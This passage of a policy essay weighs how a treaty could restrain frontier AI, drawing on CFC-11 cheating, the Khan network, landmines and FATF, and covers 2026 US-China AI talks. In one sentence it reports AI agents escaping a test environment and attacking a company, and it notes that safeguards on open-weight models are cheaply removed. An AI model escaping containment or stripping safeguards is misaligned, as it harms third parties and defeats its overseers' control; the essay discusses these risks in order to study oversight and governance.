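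Rules for websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, could slow the spread of dangerous versions. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites check users' identities and monitor use. But they admit that when people alter a model and upload it again, the original restrictions often disappear. People can also share model weights without a hosting site. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them publicly within about a week.

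Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes so little compute that rules based on training compute would miss the people who do it. A treaty would need to cover a model's capabilities as well as the size of its training run.

The United States and China may be able to agree on addressing the misuse of open models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, cite American press reports that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics scheduled for the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, though neither government officially confirmed this. Both governments want a successful open-model industry, and an attack that caused mass casualties could turn the public in either country against it. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a joint technical working group, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open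 models and perhaps to agreed red lines.

They also think such standards would be unusually easy to verify, because each country's researchers can download the other's open models and test them without an inspection visit. This would be a good way to check whether a company had followed the rules, but only after other people had the weights. To prevent a dangerous release, each side would have to let the other, or a third party both trusted, test the model while it was still secret.

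## How earlier treaties changed the conduct of private actors

States have long made agreements meant to change what factories, banks, smugglers and armed groups do, though they have never agreed to keep dangerous model weights private. Some of those agreements worked well, while others led many countries to pass laws that had little effect on the people they targeted.

### Do treaties work at all?

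The broadest evidence is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier studies of what treaties achieved. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and kept 224 studies, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools many results statistically. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, out of more than 250,000 that exist.

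The studies measured very different outcomes, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had an enforcement mechanism that let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better. Effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when a treaty came into force, so Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiation changes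 behaviour more than the resulting law does. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already proposed comparing treaties by policy area, enforcement and number of parties.

If these patterns hold for AI, having few negotiators would help an agreement between the United States and China. But the draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on inspection, and its council could not formally rule against either country without that country's consent.

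One reason not to apply the findings too literally is that a result that is not statistically significant may mean either that a treaty did nothing or that researchers had too little data to detect its effect. Another is that an average can hide a success, such as the Montreal Protocol. *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*, published in Eos, reports that every UN member had joined the treaty within about twenty years, and that the world had given up more than 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

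Researchers also struggle to separate a treaty's effects from the reasons states joined it. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2025) found that better-performing environmental organisations were associated with better environmental outcomes. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) objected that states choose which environmental treaties to join and set targets they can already reach. That would make treaties look more effective than they are. Selection can also make treaties look less effective, because repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit. Hoffman and colleagues associate the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, but almost every country has joined it, so researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison.

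*Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* argues that a fair comparison of treaties must account for the kind of problem each one addresses. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out an important difference between trade and human rights. Trade agreements exchange benefits, so a country can withdraw its own concessions if its partner cheats. A government gains nothing comparable when another government treats its own citizens better. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which is why those treaties often include inspections. A limit on AI would resemble disarmament, with some of the reciprocity of trade if the United States and China each held back only while the other did.

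Poirier and Hoffman themselves want more and better studies. Pooled results also can't show how a promise between governments comes to affect a particular factory or bank. That requires studying individual cases.

### The foam makers who went back to CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nearly all of which came from private companies. Governments imposed the limits on those companies through national bans. The parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-party states, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. A fund helped factories in developing countries pay for new equipment. DuPont, the largest American producer, could sell replacements.

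Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Governments reported that they had ended its production by 2010, after which its concentration in the air should have fallen faster, but it fell more slowly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was emitting more of it.

Two monitoring networks measured the gas's concentration at 13 remote sites, and scientists used the changes to estimate global emissions. To find where the gas came from, they used wind data to trace plumes of polluted air detected at two stations in eastern Asia. Much of the increase came from Shandong and Hebei, two of the Chinese provinces where local officials had been hiding other air pollution from Beijing.

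| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 69 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) gives the world figures, with an uncertainty of about 10 thousand tonnes. The Chinese figures come from a factsheet by NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the networks. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the rise. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because the networks have gaps.

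The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found some of the companies responsible. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) describes evidence of CFC-11 use from 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces. The companies knew it was illegal. Fortune (2018) reported that they told the group CFC-11 was cheaper and made better foam.

China's environment ministry disputed the evidence that emissions had risen in the country's eastern provinces, but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Chinese authorities later reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production sites, though idw, a German science news service, notes that inspectors found far less than the measurements implied. China's plastics industry association urged its members to boycott the illegal chemicals, according to the EIA.

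By the end of 2019, before the pandemic shut factories, emissions were back to their earlier level. Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of two gases connected with making CFC-11 had also risen and fallen, which suggests that factories in the region had been producing CFC-11 as well as using it. The improvement seems to have lasted for at least one related gas, CFC-12. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, regard its decline as evidence of a successful phase-out.

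This fits poorly with the finding that transparency makes no difference. Scientists exposed the cheating, and China then used its own police and inspectors against the companies. Enforcement did matter, but it came from the host state, and no treaty body fined or suspended China.

The Montreal Protocol's exemptions may do more damage than the illegal factories. The treaty still lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects far larger losses. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* gives the paper's estimate as 3.6%, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6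 to 11 years. The MIRI draft's exceptions for medical AI and self-driving cars could cause similar trouble.

### Chemical weapons after the Tokyo attack

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not come into force until April 1997, although some people cite the attack as one of its failures. At the time of the attack, Japan had signed but not ratified the convention, and no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin.

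Aum had money, trained chemists and a purpose-built factory, and bought its ingredients through front companies. It had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. Police had begun to suspect the sect by the end of that year, but did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack.

Within about a month, Japan had passed a law to implement the convention and another aimed specifically at sarin. It ratified the convention that September. Other countries passed their own implementing laws over the next few years. A supplier that received an order like Aum's would now have a legal reason to ask questions, and police could make arrests before an attack.

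Laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention could do little where governments had lost control. Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria, made its own sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that it had used the agent in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Iraq and Syria had both joined the convention by then, but neither could send inspectors into Islamic State's territory. The group also used chlorine, which no treaty could remove from sale because cities need it to purify water.

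No private group is known to have carried out a nerve-agent attack on the scale of Tokyo since 1995. The convention's contribution to this is hard to judge, because sarin is difficult to make and spread, and most terrorists can do more damage with bombs and guns. Even Aum produced an impure batch, which its members released by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. Governments have killed more people with chemical weapons than private groups have. Syria's attack on Ghouta in August 2013 killed hundreds, and investigators found that Syria used sarin again in 2017, more than three years after joining the convention.

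### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s. He used them for Pakistan's bomb and later helped sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many of his suppliers worked in countries that had. Swiss engineers helped with the designs, a businessman in Dubai arranged deals, and a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts.

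In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of the Malaysian parts. The network had been selling to Iran since about 1987, some 16 years before the authorities broke it up. The penalties were light. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan, who still spent five years under house arrest. Malaysian police accepted that the factory had not known what the parts were for.

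The network exploited the gap between a treaty and national law. Malaysia had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but until 2010 it had no comprehensive export-control law that would have required the company to check its customer.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on television. Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the resolution requires states to outlaw private acquisition of the weapons, secure dangerous materials and control exports. States were supposed to send their first reports within six months. By 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one.

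Countries passed laws more slowly than that. The committee that oversees the resolution counted about 140 states with laws against the spread of these weapons in 2011, up from 65 in 2006. Crail's *UN Report Urges Progress on WMD Controls* reports that, between those two counts, the committee concluded that countries "need to do far more than they have already done". In a statement published by the UN, the committee's chair told the Security Council in November 2025 that states had made significant progress, but that full implementation would still take a long time.

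Those numbers are counts of laws and reports, and a government can produce both without inspecting any shipments. The committee keeps a table of measures for each country, but the UN's *1540 Matrices* says that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. No network as ambitious as Khan's has been discovered since, which is encouraging, though his went unpunished for many years. North Korea has continued to buy forbidden goods through front companies.

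One permissive country can undo much of this work. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that unregulated sellers of made-to-order DNA anywhere can become safe havens. It argues that Resolution 1540 already offers a legal basis for requiring these companies to screen orders, if states would agree that it does. An AI developer looking for chips or a data centre could exploit a permissive country in the same way.

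### Landmines outside the treaty

The campaign for the 1997 landmine treaty probably influenced some companies before the treaty existed. During the campaign, Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had made parts for anti-personnel mines, and 17 of them, including Motorola, promised to stop. The United States has never joined the treaty, so American law never imposed the treaty's obligations on those companies. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' suspicion that much of a treaty's influence comes from the campaign and negotiations around it.

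Governments that did not join the treaty also changed their conduct. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and used almost none for many years. More than 50 countries have made the mines, but only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Open trade in the mines between states nearly disappeared.

The effect on armed groups is less clear. A group can no longer easily buy mines from a factory, and dozens of groups have signed Geneva Call's deed. But others make their own mines from fertiliser, scrap and batteries. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. Clearance accounted for much of the decline. Casualties then rose as homemade mines spread through Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan.

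Landmines caused 1,945 recorded deaths and 4,325 injuries in 2024, or 17 casualties a day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025). Myanmar had the most casualties, over 2,000, as both its army and armed groups laid more mines. Casualty figures are only a rough guide to current conduct, because a mine can stay dangerous for decades. Preliminary data for 2025 from Landmine Monitor (2026) cover 40 countries, most of them parties to the mine ban treaty.

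Governments have also been leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 166 parties and 31 states outside the treaty, and reports extensive mine use by Russia and Myanmar, neither of which is a party.

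The five states withdrew lawfully, because the treaty allows withdrawal by states that are not at war. Ukraine, which is at war, tried to suspend its obligations, and a speaker at a press conference held by UNIDIR (2025), a UN research institute, explained that the treaty applies under any circumstances. The five states had accepted the ban while they felt safe. Mines are a minor weapon, and if governments return to using them when a neighbour becomes a threat, they may well also abandon limits on a technology they think could decide a war.

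### How a list moves banks

The G7 countries and some others set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them. Many banks give its decisions more attention than most companies ever give a treaty.

Experts from other countries visit each country to examine its laws and how well it enforces them. If they find serious weaknesses that the government doesn't fix, FATF can put the country on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. A much shorter "black list" has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF doesn't issue fines, but banks elsewhere check the lists and treat customers from a listed country as riskier, partly because their own regulators expect them to. A bank in London may ask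 a bank in the listed country for more documents, charge it higher fees, or close the account it uses to make payments in pounds or dollars. Businesses in the listed country then complain to their government, which gives it a reason to change its laws.

In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An earlier analysis of bank payment messages found up to 10% fewer payments into listed countries and no clear change in payments out of them. Countries often have other troubles when they are listed, which may explain some of the decline.

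Governments do respond to being put on the grey list. While Pakistan was on it, from 2018 to 2022, it passed a series of laws. Its courts also convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism, after years of failed cases against him.

Criminals have been harder to influence. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money. Banks have also dropped honest customers to avoid trouble. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including one that Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad.

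A similar body for AI could list countries that fail to supervise their data centres. Chip makers and cloud companies would take the place of the banks and could refuse to serve customers there. No parliament would need to ratify the arrangement. But a bank needs access to dollars every day, while a chip keeps working once it has crossed the border, so a listing would be better at stopping a project from growing than at shutting it down.

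### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table sets out the features most likely to affect whether states can control private conduct. The entries are rough judgements.

| Activity | Who can do it | How visible it is | Alternatives | Gain from a breach | Harm from one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFC-11 | Many chemical plants | High, since the gas shows up in the air | Good, slightly dearer | Small savings | Slight |
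| Making nerve agents | A few skilled groups | Low before an attack | Bombs and guns | Little | Dozens to thousands of casualties |
| Selling centrifuge parts | Many engineering firms | Low, as parts look ordinary | Other customers | Millions of dollars | Perhaps a new nuclear state |
| Laying mines | Almost any armed group | Low | Other weapons | Military advantage | A few casualties |
| Laundering money | Thousands of banks, countless customers | Moderate, through payment records | Lawful business, for banks | Large fees and profits | Usually small |
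| Training frontier AI | A few large companies | High for big sites, low for small ones | Existing models and narrower AI | Billions of dollars, perhaps military dominance | Unknown, possibly human extinction |

Frontier AI has few developers, an advantage that most earlier regimes lacked. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, compared with the thousands of workshops that can machine centrifuge parts. Export controls should therefore work better against a secret AI project than they did against A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, if states impose them before the chips are exported.

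Violations of an AI treaty, however, would be harder to detect than violations of the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 escapes from factories and spreads around the world through the atmosphere, so a scientist in Hawaii can detect cheating in China without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no such trace, so the parties to an AI treaty would need inspectors, chip records and informants, and a host state could obstruct all of them.

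Copying also makes open-weight models harder to control than CFC-11. A foam company needs a fresh supply of CFC-11 for every batch, so closing the plants that made it cut off all their customers. Once a developer publishes a model, its users need nothing more from the developer. In that respect, open-weight models are more like homemade mines, which armed groups kept making after the factories closed. In one way they are harder to control than mines, because copying a file takes almost no materials or labour.

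Aum failed to make good sarin partly because written instructions cannot replace experience. A small group that wants to train a frontier model from scratch similarly lacks the skills, and also lacks the chips. But unlike a working sarin factory, a trained model can be downloaded. It already contains much of the skill that went into making it, and it may be able to help with the next step.

The incentives look worst of all, because a frontier developer might earn billions from a breach and its government might hope for military dominance. The foam makers broke the law to save a little on materials, and China had no reason to protect them once they had become an embarrassment. Existing models would satisfy many ordinary customers, as replacement gases satisfied honest foam makers, but not someone who wanted to be ahead of everyone else. Among the earlier cases, nuclear weapons come closest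 to combining a large gain for states with great danger to others, and several states acquired them despite the treaty.

#### When one failure is too many

A sceptic can accept that all these regimes did some good and still doubt that we can learn much from them about superintelligence. The ozone layer survived years of illegal CFC-11 production. Millions of people are safer because of the landmine treaty, even though armed groups still lay mines. Banks launder less than they otherwise might. In each case, stopping most violations prevents most of the harm, but that would not be enough if a single unlawful superintelligence could kill everyone.

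Suppose that outsiders make 40 attempts at something a treaty forbids, and that the treaty stops each one with a probability of 95%. For a pollutant, this prevents about 95% of the damage. For a superintelligence, the unilateralist's curse applies, because a single success could be enough to cause the harm. If the attempts are independent, the treaty has only a 13% chance of stopping all 40. Reducing the risk of any success to 10% would require stopping each attempt with a probability of 99.7%, and none of the five regimes has come near that. If there were only two attempts, however, stopping each with a probability of 95% would be enough. The chip supply could make serious attempts rare, and this matters more for AI than it did for pollution.

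Most breaches of an AI treaty would not be fatal, although the sceptic also assumes that every one would be. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which many developers have already exceeded without building a superintelligence. If a company secretly trained a model with three times the permitted compute, it would break the treaty, but everyone would probably survive, and the other parties could find the project and stop it before it went further. A treaty that sets its limit well below the dangerous level can survive some violations, as the Montreal Protocol did.

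A treaty helps only if the parties find violations in time. Scientists took about six years to report the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and governments took 16 years to break up the Khan network. Japanese police had nine months after Aum's first sarin attack but didn't act in time to prevent the second. A hidden project with 100,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two months, though building a superintelligence might take much longer. Parties could give themselves more time by lowering the compute limit, but they would then have to forbid more harmless work and persuade more companies and governments to accept the loss.

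## Will the host states commit, and can they hold others to it?

The governments of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together bring nearly all frontier AI development, and the chips it depends on, under a treaty. The United States and China have begun formal talks about AI, but by early December 2026 neither had promised to limit what its companies build.

### The smallest useful membership

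In a post about countries that refuse to join its proposed halt to superintelligence, the MIRI Technical Governance Team treats the United States and China as necessary members. It names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the other countries that control crucial parts of the chip supply. South Korea belongs on the list because two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean.

| Government | Main companies it could regulate | If it stayed out |
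|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Micron | The leading developers could carry on |
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba, Huawei | Strong open-weight models would keep appearing, and Huawei could sell chips abroad |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Outsiders could order advanced chips |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Outsiders could buy high-bandwidth memory |
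| Netherlands | ASML | Outsiders could equip new chip factories |

Five is a rough count. Japan could be a sixth, because its companies sell chemicals and machines that chip factories elsewhere would struggle to replace. Britain could be a seventh, because Google DeepMind is based in London, although the United States can regulate the company's American parent.

Fewer governments might be enough to stop an outsider from building its own advanced chip factories. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government can forbid it to sell them. But TSMC already has such machines, so without Taiwan's cooperation, TSMC could supply outsiders with chips at least until the machines needed new parts.

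China's choice matters most for chips in the long run. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, the MIRI team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China didn't join, the other four could do little about the chips Huawei already makes.

### If only one or two countries stopped

The MIRI team thinks a halt by the United States alone would most likely fail, because China would catch up and carry on. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, so at its present pace China would need about that long to reach the point where American companies had stopped. It might take longer without American models and methods to copy, since ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would then be 13 to 14 months. In September Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half",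 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Slowing down is less risky for the leader than stopping. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink their lead. ChinaTalk doubts they would lose all of it, since each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, and Chinese companies are short of chips. The United States could therefore regulate its own developers to some extent without waiting for China, but it could not halt them for long.

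If both countries halted, it would probably take much longer for anyone to overtake them. By the figures Gomes cites, they have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. If the same share holds for all AI chips, the rest of the world had very roughly 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least as many as Anthropic was using. But those chips are spread across many countries, and American cloud companies probably own a lot of them, so no third state could easily use them all for one project.

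The MIRI team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little compute "many years". That depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they become ten times more efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, a state with a thousandth of the compute used to train the best existing model could match that model after three years. If they become three times more efficient each year, it would need more than six years. A state working alone, without a worldwide industry publishing new ideas, should take longer than either estimate.

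### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying they had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the term covers today's models too. CBS News reports that China's Foreign Ministry also announced the incident channel and a further round of talks in November.

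These agreements commit the two governments to talk and to create a way of warning each other. Neither government has published rules on what must be reported or how soon. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares the warning channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In 1963, both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. If the channel had existed when AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, the United States could have argued that it had no duty to call China because the agents attacked a company based in New York.

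On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful, but either country could still release whatever models it liked.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account had one line on the subject, calling for closer coordination and for keeping AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) implies that these statements offer little reassurance.

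The most specific result of the talks concerned military AI. In an interview reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

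Spoken promises can sometimes bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had made those statements itself, clearly and in public, whereas Bessent was summarising a private conversation, and the word "major" could exclude a great deal. Even if both governments keep this promise, it does not limit the training of any model.

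The two presidents expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

#### Would either go further?

Trump has said repeatedly that he will not accept international limits. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of AI that "we have to be careful".

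American politics may change this, but slowly. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress can enact such a law if Trump signs it or two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. But it cannot negotiate a treaty, which needs a willing president and normally two-thirds of the Senate. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, one economist said the election had left Trump less room to deliver what he promised China.

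Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government policy framework published in September lists loss of control among the risks. Thorbecke argues that a Communist Party so determined to keep control of the country has little reason to let autonomous machines operate out of control. This gives China a motive to restrain its own developers even if it gets nothing in return.

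China may still refuse inspections. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The institute also sees no reason for the United States to restrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate the industry at home. Both obstacles would be serious for the MIRI draft, in which American and Chinese inspectors would examine training code together. They matter less for an exchange of warnings, which may be why the two governments started with that.

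### The Call for Control

Smaller countries have asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, asks companies to develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

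Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch. It does not oblige them to do anything. It describes testing as "mandatory" but creates no law requiring it, and a government could fulfill the third request merely by discussing a new institution.

Of the five governments that could cover most frontier AI, only the Netherlands signed. The United States, China and South Korea did not, and neither did Japan, Britain or India. Taiwan is not on the list either. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Between them, these countries have talent, money and data centres, but no developer near the frontier.

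The Call remains open to other countries. It could still be useful as a draft agenda because it calls for agreed thresholds for when governments should act, which the US–China channel lacks.

### Non-party states as havens

A country outside a treaty could weaken it without trying to build a superintelligence. Companies might move forbidden research there, or a member country might secretly use laboratories there to break its own promises. The MIRI team also worries that companies in such countries would not have to pay for inspections or safety measures, which would give their rivals in member countries a reason to lobby against the treaty.

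All these countries would need monitoring, and the cost would be hardest on small members with few spies of their own. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for much of the early monitoring.

As more countries banned large training runs, those that still allowed them could charge developers more, much as tax havens profit from other countries' taxes. The last countries to join the ban might therefore need the largest rewards, or the strongest pressure.

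Host states need not be hostile or isolated, and a government can sincerely want safer AI while also wanting the rent from a data centre. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get round American export controls. Singapore had signed the Call for Control two months earlier.

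A haven would struggle to renew its equipment, however. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a country that could not buy replacements would slowly lose its ability to compete. Most countries with many advanced chips also rely on trade with the United States, China or both, so those two would have a lot of influence if they acted together.

### How members could press outsiders

Members cannot accuse a state that never joined the treaty of breaching it, but they can withhold benefits they do not owe it, including any trade they have not promised. They could go further against a party that broke the treaty by suspending some of their own obligations towards it, in proportion to the breach and without using force.

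#### Access to technology

The gentlest method is to reward countries for joining. The MIRI team would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes and would offer poorer countries technical help, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civil nuclear power. Richer members would bear the cost, but there is no legal obstacle and little risk of escalation. If countries used the clusters over the internet, the coalition could also immediately cut off a member that cheated, which it could not do with chips it had already delivered.

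This should attract a government that wants better hospitals or weather forecasts. It has much less to offer a government that wants a superintelligence.

#### Export controls

Members could refuse to sell outsiders chips and chipmaking machines. Governments are largely free to control such exports, and world trade rules have an exception for security. But exporters lose customers, and the target may retaliate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule. It had already restricted exports of rare earths, which many manufacturers need, in response to American tariffs in 2025.

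Controls can also encourage the target to make its own chips. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives the example of SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls. But being able to make phone chips doesn't mean being able to equip a competitive AI data centre, and Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, but Huawei's limited share of the world's AI compute partly supports his claim. Controls should work better against a smaller haven, because few countries have a chipmaker comparable to SMIC.

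US export controls on chips slow Chinese developers, but they also anger a government whose agreement the United States would need. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training, and Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. But if China received the chips first and then left the agreement, it would have more computing power than before. Any such sale would be safer if the chips went only to monitored sites.

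#### Sanctions

Wider sanctions could restrict a haven's trade, finance and visas. Governments can impose many of these restrictions on their own, subject to any trade agreements they have signed. Only the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, can oblige every country to impose them. Sanctions are expensive for exporters and for ordinary people in the target country, and they leave its leaders with less to lose from further defiance.

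The MIRI team cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sanctions made North Korea poorer and perhaps warned other states, but it still has nuclear weapons.

Governments could also punish companies rather than countries. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) doesn't make this conditional on a treaty. A large market such as the EU could impose such a ban alone. The threat would matter to a developer that needed European customers, but it would have little effect on a secret project with nothing to sell.

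#### Sabotage and force

If sanctions fail, the MIRI draft allows members to disrupt a project by hacking and then to seize or disable its hardware. Both have precedents in attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the bombing as evidence that this kind of enforcement has worked before, and argues that governments should make the threat very clear so that nobody miscalculates.

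The bombing is better evidence that governments will use force than that force works. Within two days, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Fifteen months later, Trump and Xi were still declaring that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon.

Force would usually be illegal as well. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but imminence would be hard to show for a model that did not yet exist, when experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. An AI treaty could not by itself authorise such attacks, because states' duties under the Charter override their other agreements.

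Cyberattacks carry a lower risk of war, partly because the attacker can deny them, but many would probably also violate the target's sovereignty. The risk of war is greatest if the haven has nuclear weapons or an ally that does. A threat to bomb a data centre in Russia could lead to nuclear war, and Russia's leaders might not believe in the danger the threat was meant to prevent.

A treaty can preserve some duties for a state that joined and later left, because that state once consented to them, but it cannot impose such duties on a state that never joined. The MIRI team would require a former member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would keep it exposed to Protective Actions afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

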